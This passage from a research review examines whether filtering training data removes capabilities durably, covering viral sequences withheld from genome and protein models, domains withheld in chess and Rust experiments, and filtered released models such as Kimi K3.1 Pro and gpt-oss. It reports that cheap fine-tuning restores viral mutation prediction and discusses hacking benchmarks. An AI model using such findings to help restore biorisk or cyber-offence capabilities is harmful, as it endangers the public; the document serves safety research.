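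Testing whether prerequisites affect relearning would require two models that lack the same facts, only one of which has kept the relevant general biology. The fine-tuning data would have to leave out that general biology, or the other model could learn it from that data. Shilov and colleagues' broader filter is the nearest published example, but their fine-tuning data could have supplied the missing background.

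Teaching a model the same new facts in two vocabularies, one that it knows and one that it has never seen, could separate the effect of unfamiliar tokens from the effect of missing facts. A further check could use a propensity, such as writing abuse. Rathi and Radford's point suggests that a model would be slow to learn to write abusive slang if it had never seen the words. A slow return would count against the simple rule that propensities come back quickly.

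These comparisons would also need a common measure, such as the number of fine-tuning tokens required to match an unfiltered model. The existing studies differ in subject, number of facts, vocabulary, model size and test, so their results fit any of the four explanations, or several together.

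## Viral sequences removed from genome and protein models

Biologists train some models on DNA and protein sequences instead of text. A few developers have left out the sequences of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, for the same reason that others filter out virology papers. If a subject's name were enough to predict how quickly a model relearns it, these models should relearn virology about as quickly as language models do.

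A genome model learns to predict the next base in a DNA sequence, which is written with four letters, one for each kind of base. A protein model is trained on chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and usually learns by filling in hidden ones. Both learn which sequences are typical of living things from the sequences themselves, not from written statements about viruses. A mutation that makes a sequence less typical often damages the protein.

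The best-known filtered example is Evo 2, a genome model trained on up to 9.3 trillion bases. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that the training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. Such filters are rare. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, and apart from leading language models, only 1.4% have any documented safeguard. About a third of those, or roughly six models, filter their training data. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights.

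### Measuring what a sequence model knows

Loss works the same way as it does for text. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, *e*^loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A genome model that guesses evenly among the four bases has a perplexity of 4.

A more practical test is whether the model can predict the effects of mutations. Laboratories make many altered versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. The model ranks the same versions by how probable it considers them, and researchers compare the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

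ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of versions and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of version *i*. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. If a model ranks four versions correctly except that it swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth, ρ is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Models do much worse than this on viral proteins.

### Evo 2 before and after fine-tuning

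Brixi and colleagues checked their filter and found that Evo 2 had high perplexity on the excluded viruses. Its probabilities also did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from viruses that infect people.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how long the effect of removing viral sequences lasts. Their set of tests, BioRiskEval, includes about 156,000 mutations from 16 sets of laboratory measurements. The 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 started with an average rank correlation of 0.034. Fine-tuning it on viral sequences for 2,000 steps, which took about 29 hours on one processor, raised the average to 0.164, close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

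A correlation of 0.164 is still very weak, since it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the measured ranks. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes even 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse. It is also unclear how much of the lost ability returned, because nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. ESM-2 is a different kind of model and does relatively poorly on viruses, so Evo 2 may have matched it without regaining everything the filter removed.

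Some of the ability may have survived the filter. Without changing Evo 2, Wei and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict mutation effects from the model's internal activity. The probe learned from 5,600 measured mutations and reached a correlation of 0.159 on the rest, almost as high as the fine-tuned model's. They conclude that Evo 2 had already encoded this knowledge despite the filter.

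Their control experiment weakens this conclusion. They trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlation was 52.8% higher, so the Llama probe reached about 0.10. A probe could therefore reach nearly two thirds of Evo 2's correlation without a genome model, presumably because it learned from the laboratory measurements. The remaining third is better evidence that the retained sequences had taught Evo 2 something about viral proteins.

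Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and measured its perplexity on held-out relatives. When the held-out species belonged to the same genus as the training viruses, perplexity fell to its level on harmless bacterial DNA within 50 steps. It fell much less on more distant relatives. When they held out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, perplexity fell by only about 20% in one case and hardly at all in another.

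*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) also found a partial and weak recovery in Evo 2. Training on bacteriophages helped less than training on the kind of virus the developers had withheld.

### How well sequence models handle viruses

Weak performance on viruses is common even among models whose developers did not try to exclude them. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 models of DNA and RNA. In one task, a small classifier used each model's internal activity to predict what kind of organism a virus infects. With the largest version of Evo 2, the classifier's F-score was 81 out of 100 on viruses from genera it had not seen in training, but 46 on viruses discovered after those it was trained on. BLAST, a much older program that looks up similar known sequences, scored 93 and 66, respectively.

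The models were worse at writing sequences. Ye and colleagues gave them the beginnings of viral genes to complete, then compared the predicted structures of 1,143 of the proteins with those of their natural counterparts. Only 22 had a similar overall fold, and the best matches tended to be short proteins and ones from bacteriophages. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) likewise reports that biological models still generalize poorly, particularly when they predict the effects of mutations in viruses.

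Broad training data mattered more than size in ViroBench. Ye and colleagues trained a model with 436,000 weights on a varied mixture that included viruses, and its average score was 67.5% higher than that of a much larger model with the same design. But the model AIDO.DNA did well without any viruses in its training data. It scored 70 at classifying viruses from unfamiliar genera, compared with 76 for the best model trained on viruses and 58 for Evo 2. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned from remnants of ancient viruses in the genomes of other organisms, but they did not test this.

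### Protein models with and without viruses

Evo 2 has no matching model trained on unfiltered data, so measuring relearning properly required new models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues pretrained models with the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on the full data and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. A wider one removed all viral proteins, and the widest also removed closely related proteins from other organisms.

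Removing all viral proteins raised loss on viral proteins more in larger models, by 0.006 in the smallest and 0.173 in the largest. The largest model's average rank correlation for viral mutations also fell by 0.124. Loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any size, so the filter was selective.

The filtered models still learned something about viruses from the other proteins. The correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, and by 0.071, or 36% as much, from the smallest to the largest filtered one. The 36% is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval from 13% to 60%.

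#### Training on the withheld sequences

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. Average performance on both measures returned to the unfiltered level at every model size. For the largest model, even the slowest recovery cost less than $80 in computing. Performance on a few individual sets of mutations remained below the unfiltered level, and the models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins.

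Larger models needed more training to recover. On bacteriophages and unclassified viruses, the slowest group to recover, the two smallest models recovered within 131 million tokens (here, amino acids), while the two largest needed around a billion. Larger models improved faster per step but had more to regain. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with medical text, by contrast, document-filtered models of all sizes needed about the same small number of tokens.

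The amount of training needed for relearning also differed among viruses. In the model with 650 million weights, some groups of viral proteins had recovered by the first measurement, while the slowest took about seven times as much training or more. The group with the largest initial gap after filtering was among the first to recover. The size of the gap therefore didn't reliably predict how much training relearning would take, as Rathi and Radford also found with medicine.

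#### The gap that remained without the withheld sequences

Someone without the withheld sequences might instead fine-tune a filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned three of their largest models on the same measurements: an unfiltered model, a model trained with the widest filter, and a copy of that filtered model further trained on the withheld sequences. They then tested all three on viral proteins that the measurements did not cover. The table compares each filtered model's average rank correlation with the unfiltered model's.

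| Fine-tuning on measurements | Filtered model | Filtered model trained on the withheld sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 lower | 0.025 higher |
| Non-viral proteins only | 0.091 lower | Within 0.003 |
| Viral and non-viral proteins | 0.063 lower | Within 0.001 |

After fine-tuning on the mixture, the filtered model was still 0.063 behind, while the model that had seen the withheld sequences had no measurable gap. The 0.063 gap is somewhat uncertain because the test used only 18 sets of viral measurements. The gap's 95% confidence interval is 0.033 to 0.097, but a stricter test that corrects for multiple comparisons gives *p* = 0.12. On 16 other sets of measurements from viruses unrelated to the fine-tuning data, the filtered model was 0.094 behind.

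Fine-tuning on non-viral measurements alone also raised the filtered model's correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which is 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. Part of the skill of predicting viral mutations is evidently general and can be learned from other proteins. The unfiltered model improved from the same data too, so the gap between the two models narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091.

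These results come from one kind of model and a single pretraining run for each combination of size and filter. The effect of filtering was still growing when pretraining stopped, so models trained for longer might have more to relearn.

### Virology in text and in sequences

O'Brien and colleagues' language models had not regained their exam scores after 305 million tokens of biomedical papers. The largest protein model regained its ability to predict viral mutations within its budget, but the two budgets need a common unit. Training compute is roughly

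6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

which gives about 13 exaFLOPs for the language models, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Maiwald and colleagues report 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the protein model, which the same formula converts to between about 270 and 390 million tokens.

| | Biology filtered from text | Viruses filtered from protein sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
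| Test | Exam questions | Predicting the effects of mutations |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 305 million | About 270 to 390 million |
| Compute | About 13 exaFLOPs | 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs |
| Caught up with the unfiltered model? | No | Yes |

Fine-tuning on a similar number of tokens restored the filtered capability in the protein model but not in the language models. The language models might have needed only a little more training, but nobody knows how much. Both amounts of fine-tuning are cheap.

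The order reverses when relearning is measured by loss. Filtered language models regained their loss on medical or biological text after between 0.1 million and 92 million tokens, whereas the largest protein models needed around a billion tokens for the slowest group of viruses. Neither the label "virology" nor the type of data filtered, text or sequences, is therefore enough to predict how many tokens relearning will take.

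### Is shared structure the reason?

One possible reason the protein models recovered is that viral proteins share structure with proteins the filter left in. Retroviruses, for instance, have an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and mobile stretches of DNA in plants and animals encode a related enzyme. Learning the second enzyme gives a model much of what it needs for the first. In terms of knowledge space theory, the retained sequences would have supplied the prerequisites for many viral proteins, leaving those proteins on the model's outer fringe.

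*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin et al., 2026) offers some support. In one series of models, the share of human viral proteins that the model predicted about as well as ordinary cellular ones rose from 5% to 17% as the models grew from 300 million to 6 billion weights. Two virus families, one of them the retroviruses, gained about 60 percentage points, while several others hardly improved. Bigot and colleagues suggest that the families that improve may be those with relatives in cells, but they did not test this. The models in that series had also seen viruses in pretraining, so the result does not measure relearning.

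Maiwald and colleagues' widest filter is a more direct test because it also removed the relatives. In the largest model, this raised the loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086, about half as much again as removing the viruses alone, so the relatives help a model predict viral proteins. But the models caught up when fine-tuned on viral proteins alone. If the relatives are prerequisites, the models must have learned the shared patterns from the viral sequences.

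Other results from the same study fit the idea less well. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the increase in the largest model's loss when the filter removed all viruses but kept their relatives. If the relatives were good substitutes, the loss on retroviruses should have risen less. It may have risen most because the unfiltered model predicted retroviruses best, so its predictions had the most room to get worse. Transfer between viral families was also limited. Filtering some families barely affected the others, and leaving retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data did not make the other viruses harder to relearn.

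The tests might explain the difference from text. Researchers read a protein model's predictions about mutations directly from the probabilities it is trained to assign, so fine-tuning on viral sequences practises almost exactly what the test measures. A language model has to store a particular fact from a paper and use it to answer a differently worded question. The protein models also had less performance to regain, since even the largest unfiltered one had a correlation of only about 0.26 on the viral test proteins.

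Shared structure is therefore still a conjectured explanation for why sequences and text differ. Results from the wider filter show that shared structure affects how well a model predicts viruses before fine-tuning, but the published results do not isolate its effect on how much fine-tuning a model needs to relearn them.

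## Experiments that remove one domain and later return it

Most of the filtering studies removed a single subject and used their own tests, so apparent differences between subjects may come from differences in the experiments. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, come closest to comparing domains on equal terms. They withheld several skills and three domains, all harmless, while training the models on everything else. They then returned the missing material and measured how much training the models needed to catch up.

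### Withholding a skill's examples

To filter out single skills, Marosi and Antal left the text intact but stopped the model from learning to predict certain tokens, as Rathi and Radford did in one of their medical filters. The chess models are trained on game records to predict each move. A player in check, whose king is under attack, must deal with the attack immediately. Check occurs on about 7% of boards, and the researchers switched off learning from the moves played there.

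| Training data | What the researchers withheld | Size of the models that got it back |
|---|---|---|
| Chess games | Replies to check | 9.7 to 431 million weights |
| Games of Othello, a board game | Passing when no move is possible | 9.7 to 64 million |
| Molecules written as strings of characters | The digit that closes a ring of atoms | 9.7 to 163 million |
| Web text | Agreement of verbs such as "is" and "are" with their subjects | 9.7 million to 7 billion |
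| Web text | The capitals of countries | 7 billion |
| Web text | Documents on astronomy, in Chinese or with code in the language Rust | 20 to 300 million, and 7 billion for Rust |

### How general progress substitutes for examples

A model with more training may do better at a withheld skill simply because it is better at everything. Marosi and Antal therefore compare models with the same background loss, which is the loss on held-out data apart from the withheld tokens. For a chess position, the odds of a good reply are the probability the model gives to legal moves, divided by the probability it gives to moves that leave the king under attack. If a model learns from only a fraction *f* of the replies to check, they predict that

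odds = *f* × (odds with all replies) + (1 − *f*) × (odds with none).

Suppose the odds of a legal reply are 9 for a model that learned from all the replies and 1 for a model that learned from none. A model that learned from 10% of them should have odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, which is a 64% chance. The formula closely matched the results for chess and capitals without any fitting, but it was less accurate for the six other skills tested.

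The contribution of the remaining data, which they call corpus support, is

τ = (odds with none) / (odds with all − odds with none),

or 1/8 in this example. In the chess models it fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as background loss improved, because the models that had learned from replies to check pulled ahead. This agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering leaves larger models further behind.

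A model can still learn a great deal about a skill from the data that remains after filtering. Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on games without any checks. When these models were shown a check for the first time, the legal reply they ranked highest was the move played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all the replies and 29% for random choice.

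The models mainly lacked the rule that a player must answer a check. A model that had not learned from replies to check put about half its probability on moves that would have been legal without the check. When training included those replies again, the model quickly stopped favoring such moves, but its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same. In the terms of knowledge space theory, it had most of the prerequisites and was missing an item on its outer fringe.

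However, even a skill as small as replying to check has separate parts, which an analyst would miss by treating it as a single item. A player cannot block a check by a knight, so replies to knight checks never include blocking. After practice on 3,072 such replies, a model gave legal moves a probability of 90% in other knight checks, up from 57%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability of a legal move fell slightly, from 39% to 35%.

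### How much training the return took

Marosi and Antal measure relearning by dividing the tokens a model needs after the domain returns by the tokens a model of the same size needs to learn the skill from random starting weights. For the chess models with the lowest background loss, this share was between 0.10% and 0.78%, or between 3.1% and 7.5% when the steps that prepared the training program for the return are included.

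A well-trained model might learn anything faster, so the researchers also taught the models a false rule that relabelled the moves in a fixed, arbitrary way. Models with random starting weights learned the true and false rules about equally fast. Models that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one, so at least part of their advantage came from knowledge that fits the real game.

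Models also needed fewer tokens when they had made more general progress before the return. Marosi and Antal returned the capitals to two 7-billion-parameter models at several points in training. From the last point, the models needed 1.8% and 1.1% of the usual tokens. From the two points before that, they needed 11% to 22%. From the three earliest points, neither model reached the required level within 592 million tokens.

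The best predictor of how much training a model needed to relearn a skill was the performance of a reference model of the same size and background loss that had never had the skill withheld. For each unit by which the reference model's log-odds exceeded the required level, the training needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text and about fourfold for molecules. Among models that scored near the bottom on the withheld skill, this measure correctly ordered 85% of pairs by the training they needed. Background loss alone correctly ordered 77%, and the models' own scores 53%, barely better than chance.

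The measure successfully predicted how much training relearning would take, but it does not use prerequisites. All the pairs came from within one kind of data, so the result does not show that the measure can predict which of two domains a model will relearn faster. The measure also requires a reference model trained on the withheld material.

Models usually learned a skill faster if they had once known it. Chess models that had never learned to answer check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it, even when both started from the same performance. For verb agreement, the factor was only 0.8 to 2.7. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a small advantage in speech models, which relearned a language they had once heard in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never heard it.

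A leaky filter has a similar effect. Chess models that had learned from 3% of the replies to check needed a quarter as much training after the replies were returned as models that had learned from none.

### Rust in a 7-billion-weight model

Rust is a programming language. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-weight model on 3.9 billion tokens of general text after filtering out about 97% of the Rust. On tokens that require knowledge of Rust, its predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 76% for a matching model trained without the filter. Both models then continued training on unfiltered text, about 0.22% of which was Rust.

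| Part of the accuracy gap closed | Tokens after the return | Tokens the unfiltered model had needed | Share | Share including Rust the filter missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 450 million | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 1.20 billion | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 2.59 billion | 13% | 18% |

The proportion of Rust is the same throughout the unfiltered text, so any fraction of its tokens contains the same fraction of its Rust tokens. But the fourth column leaves out about 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter missed, as many as 117 million tokens of unfiltered text contain. Adding 117 million to 9.4 million gives about 126 million, or 28% of 450 million. With the missed tokens included, the filtered model needed between an eighth and a little over a quarter of the usual number of Rust tokens.

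The ability to write valid programs returned later. The researchers gave the models 212 programming tasks, sampled ten answers to each and tried to compile them.

| Tokens after the return | Filtered model: programs that compiled | Unfiltered model: programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% | 44.7% |
| 63 million | 16.8% | – |
| 126 million | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| 252 million | 28.5% | – |
| 500 million | 37.4% | 41.1% |

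After 63 million tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting Rust tokens, but no more of its programs compiled than before. One wrong line can stop a program from compiling, so the share that compiles may lag even if the model's knowledge of Rust improves steadily. In the fine-tuning experiments on medical text, a measure of prediction also recovered before a measure of use.

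By 500 million tokens, the gap had shrunk from 27.1 to 3.7 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. About 3.6 points of the reduction came from a drop in the unfiltered model's rate. By then, the filtered model had trained on about 1.4 million Rust tokens, including those the filter had missed, compared with about 9.8 million for the unfiltered model. This 14% share does not measure how much data relearning needs relative to learning without filtering, because the unfiltered model may have reached a rate of 37% much earlier in its training.

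Neither model was good at Rust. When the filtered data was returned, 3.8% of the filtered model's programs and 7.3% of the unfiltered model's passed tests that checked whether they did the task. After 500 million tokens, the figures were 6.3% and 7.6%.

### Comparing astronomy, Rust and Chinese

Marosi and Antal also removed each of the three domains from smaller models and then returned it. The table shows how many domain tokens each model needed to close half of its accuracy gap, as a share of the number an unfiltered model had needed.

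| Weights | Astronomy | Rust | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 3.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 60 million | 7.5% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 150 million | 3.7% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| 300 million | 1.9% | 4.8% | More than 5.9% |

No domain consistently returned fastest. In the researchers' statistical analysis, a single figure of 4.7% for all domains and sizes fit the results better than a separate figure for each domain. But each entry comes from one training run, and results typically varied by a factor of about 1.5, so the analysis could have missed modest differences. Only one of the 12 models closed three quarters of its gap before training stopped.

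The three domains therefore have no clear ranking that prerequisite depth could explain. Marosi and Antal did not map the domains' prerequisites or count their facts. Their measure could also hide the effect of the number of facts. If one domain had ten times as many facts as another, it might take ten times as many tokens to learn, both from random weights and after the domain is returned, and the share would be the same.

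#### Overlap with the retained data

The chess experiments test overlap more directly. In some positions, the king is not in check, but a careless move would expose it to attack. When the researchers also withheld learning from these positions, corpus support for replies to check fell by 63%. Withholding random sets of positions lowered it by 33% or 19%. The models had evidently learned much of what they knew about check from related positions. But this result concerns performance before the withheld material is returned, and the researchers do not report how much training these models would need to relearn it.

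In another experiment, the researchers disrupted what seems to be a prerequisite for replying to check, which is knowing which squares the opponent attacks. They suppressed part of the internal activity through which attacked squares affect a model's king moves, and kept it suppressed while they added replies to check back to the training data. Relearning took only 2.9% more tokens than when they suppressed a random part of the activity. This is some evidence that relearning doesn't depend strongly on the prerequisite, but the suppression removed only 50% to 64% of the influence of attacked squares, and the models may have relied on the rest.

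#### The number of separate facts

Verb agreement follows one rule, while the test on capitals has 102 different answers. The 7-billion-weight models relearned agreement after about 2 to 4 million tokens, but needed at least 17.6 million for capitals. This fits the idea that a skill with many separate facts takes longer to relearn. However, verbs such as "is" and "are" are much more common in text than the names of capitals, so a model gets more practice in agreement from each million tokens. As a fraction of the tokens needed to learn the same skill from random weights, the best-trained models needed no more for capitals than for agreement.

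### Returning general text compared with fine-tuning

Marosi and Antal's design avoids two problems with fine-tuning tests. The filtered and unfiltered models learn from the same kind of text throughout, so the filtered model cannot catch up just by learning the style of journal articles. The design also includes a comparison with random starting weights, which provides the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing when they considered using relearning time to detect hidden knowledge.

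Fine-tuning tests are closer to what someone with a copy of a model's weights would do. A person who wanted a model to write Rust would use mostly Rust text, not 500 million tokens of which only 1.1 million are Rust. Training mainly on Rust might restore the ability with much less compute, though it might damage the model's other abilities. General text continues to train those abilities, but it may supply missing prerequisites, as Shilov and colleagues' mixed fine-tuning data could have.

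The results are also hard to compare with those for biology. Marosi and Antal point out that the fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues used only 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining, while the training that returned Rust used up to 13%. But the biology models were fine-tuned entirely on biomedical papers, so they received far more text on their target domain than the Rust model did. They had also trained on 550 billion tokens before fine-tuning, about 140 times as many as the Rust model. If better-trained models always needed less training to relearn, the biology models should have had an advantage, yet they did not recover in the fine-tuning they received.

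### Has anyone tested the prediction directly?

We found no study that predicts how much training a language model needs to relearn a capability from a prerequisite graph or a model of its knowledge state. Several recent studies test parts of the idea.

*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) applies knowledge space theory to eight language models and more than 18,000 students. It uses New York State's teaching standards to derive prerequisites for about 4,100 mathematics questions. When students answered a question correctly, they had also answered 93.6% of its prerequisite questions correctly, compared with an overall accuracy of 79.6%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two figures were 84.9% and 84.0%, so a correct answer to a harder question gave almost no information about whether the model could answer its prerequisites.

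The students' higher figure may partly reflect differences in ability, since strong students give more of the correct answers and also do better on the prerequisites. Errors in assigning concepts to questions are a less likely explanation, because the gap between students and models remained when Cui and colleagues used only questions they had checked. The result gives reason to doubt that a human prerequisite graph can reveal a model's knowledge state from a few answers, but it does not show whether the same graph could predict learning speed.

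Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, come closer to testing prerequisites. They trained models on 36 recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and added textbooks on the background that these documents assume. The textbooks improved learning, especially on questions that required combining facts. But when the researchers kept the total amount of training text equal, the textbooks were not consistently better than paraphrases of the documents. It also made little difference whether the textbooks came at the beginning, middle or end of training. The models could already answer many questions about the background, so the experiment could not show what happens when most prerequisites are missing. A 7-billion-weight model scored 69% on these questions before training on the textbooks and 73% afterwards.

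Some differences in learning speed have nothing to do with prerequisites. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned a model on the identification codes of 800 medical terms. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model for each code 50 times. The model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the data to reliably learn the codes it had given correctly at least once, and 11.4 passes to learn the others. The codes are arbitrary, so a prerequisite graph would put them all at about the same depth and would not predict this difference.

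Language models are not yet a dependable source of prerequisite graphs. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, asked six models which mathematics topics a student was ready to learn next. The models named exactly the right set in 61.3% of cases when they had only descriptions of the topics. This rose to only 62.8% when the models were asked to work out the prerequisites first, but to 96.3% when they were given the prerequisites.

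In an artificial grammar with a known hierarchy, a rule's depth predicts how long a model takes to learn it for the first time. Luo and colleagues found that learning time grew roughly in proportion to *m*^(ℓ+1), where ℓ is the rule's level and *m* is the number of ways to write each symbol. With *m* = 6, each further level takes about six times as much training.

For school subjects, *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) provides a graph of more than 1,300 skills that children learn up to about age ten, along with 23.4 billion tokens of matching text. Its purpose is to study how models retain and transfer skills as they learn in stages. The graph's links would need to be checked before anyone used them to predict relearning, because a language model generated them and some run the wrong way. One link, for example, runs from an English skill to a science skill that children learn a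 year earlier.

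## What released models trained on filtered data show

Most of the filtered language models described so far had 7 billion weights or fewer. Companies have also filtered the training data of some released models that are hundreds of times larger. Researchers can use these models to check whether filtering still has an effect at full scale. But to measure relearning, they would also need a copy trained without the filter, a description of the filter, and a record of the fine-tuning the filtered model needed to match that copy. Developers rarely publish any of these.

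### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from some of the training data but kept general coding material. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

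Moonshot AI removed security data from the later stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). These stages were mid-training, when a model learns from more selective text after the main part of pretraining, and reinforcement learning, when it attempts tasks and the training makes successful approaches more likely. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a "post-trained version" of its predecessor, Kimi K3. K3's original pretraining was already finished, so K3.1 Pro could keep whatever K3 had learned about hacking during that pretraining.

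This makes K3.1 Pro a poor match for the biology experiments, which filtered the target domain from the beginning. Rathi and Radford found filtering much less effective when they started it partway through pretraining, and Moonshot started even later.

Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model gets three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores, including one for a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security data:

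| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer when the data was removed, which could easily be chance. A difference of four tasks out of 42 could also be chance.

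If we take the scores at face value, the released model left 19% of tasks unsolved, twice the 9.5% for the version trained with the security data. But the released model still scored 48 percentage points higher than K3, compared with 57 points for the other version, so about five sixths of the improvement came without the security data.

This is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's explanation. Maier reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws had risen steadily as post-training grew, and that Moonshot attributed the rise to the security material in mid-training and reinforcement learning. If that material had been the main cause, removing it should have brought the score much closer to K3's.

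### Could retained prerequisites explain the small drop?

Before people can exploit a flaw in a program, they need to read code and understand how programs use memory and the operating system. Moonshot kept its general coding data, so K3.1 Pro could have learned these prerequisites. In knowledge space theory, exploiting flaws would then be on or near the model's outer fringe, so we would expect a small drop.

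Other explanations fit equally well. K3 may have learned a lot about hacking in pretraining without being able to use it. K3 did poorly in July 2026 when British and American government institutes tested it on flaws in the Chrome browser, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on other models' output, may be why. If K3 did already have the knowledge, further training of any kind might have helped K3.1 Pro use it.

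The filter may also have been incomplete. Security knowledge is scattered through ordinary programming material, since notes on bug fixes often explain the flaw. According to Maier, Moonshot's announcement gives no details of the training data, so outsiders cannot estimate how much of it the filter missed. Even a small leak could matter, as it did in Marosi and Antal's chess models.

The test may not reveal missing knowledge. Each task comes with the program's source code and a short hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the abstract that contained the answer. The flaws were also recent, so a model had to work through unfamiliar code instead of recalling a fact. A filter that removed many facts about older flaws might hardly affect the score.

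Finally, K3.1 Pro may have improved at long tasks in general, since Moonshot trained it with reinforcement learning in hundreds of domains at once. But its score on the company's own test of long programming tasks rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. Better programming alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a 48-point rise in hacking, although the two tests may not be equally sensitive to the same improvement.

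Separating these explanations would require varying the programming data as well as the security data. A company has little reason to do this, because programming is one of the main things its customers want. The experiment also tested the model only before fine-tuning. As with the models filtered for toxic text, most of the ability was never removed, so there was little to relearn.

### An independent test of the released model

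In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

| Network | K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic protections | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
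| Stronger protections | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| No known weaknesses | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks. It came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so removing the security data did not put K3.1 Pro unusually far behind.

The test does not show how much effect removing the security data had, because AISI had no version trained with that data for comparison. Faisal notes that the test also did not cover the skill Moonshot had measured, developing exploits for particular flaws. AISI did not fine-tune the model, so the results do not show how much training it would need to relearn the removed skills.

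### gpt-oss and OpenAI's worst-case test

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI removed "certain harmful data" related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons during pretraining. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it focused on hazardous biological knowledge and reused existing filters.

Those filters had already been used for GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes classifiers that removed material on weapons and hateful or violent content. OpenAI regarded filtering as an extra layer of defence and expected later stages to provide most of the benefit, because filtering alone cannot address harms that depend on context.

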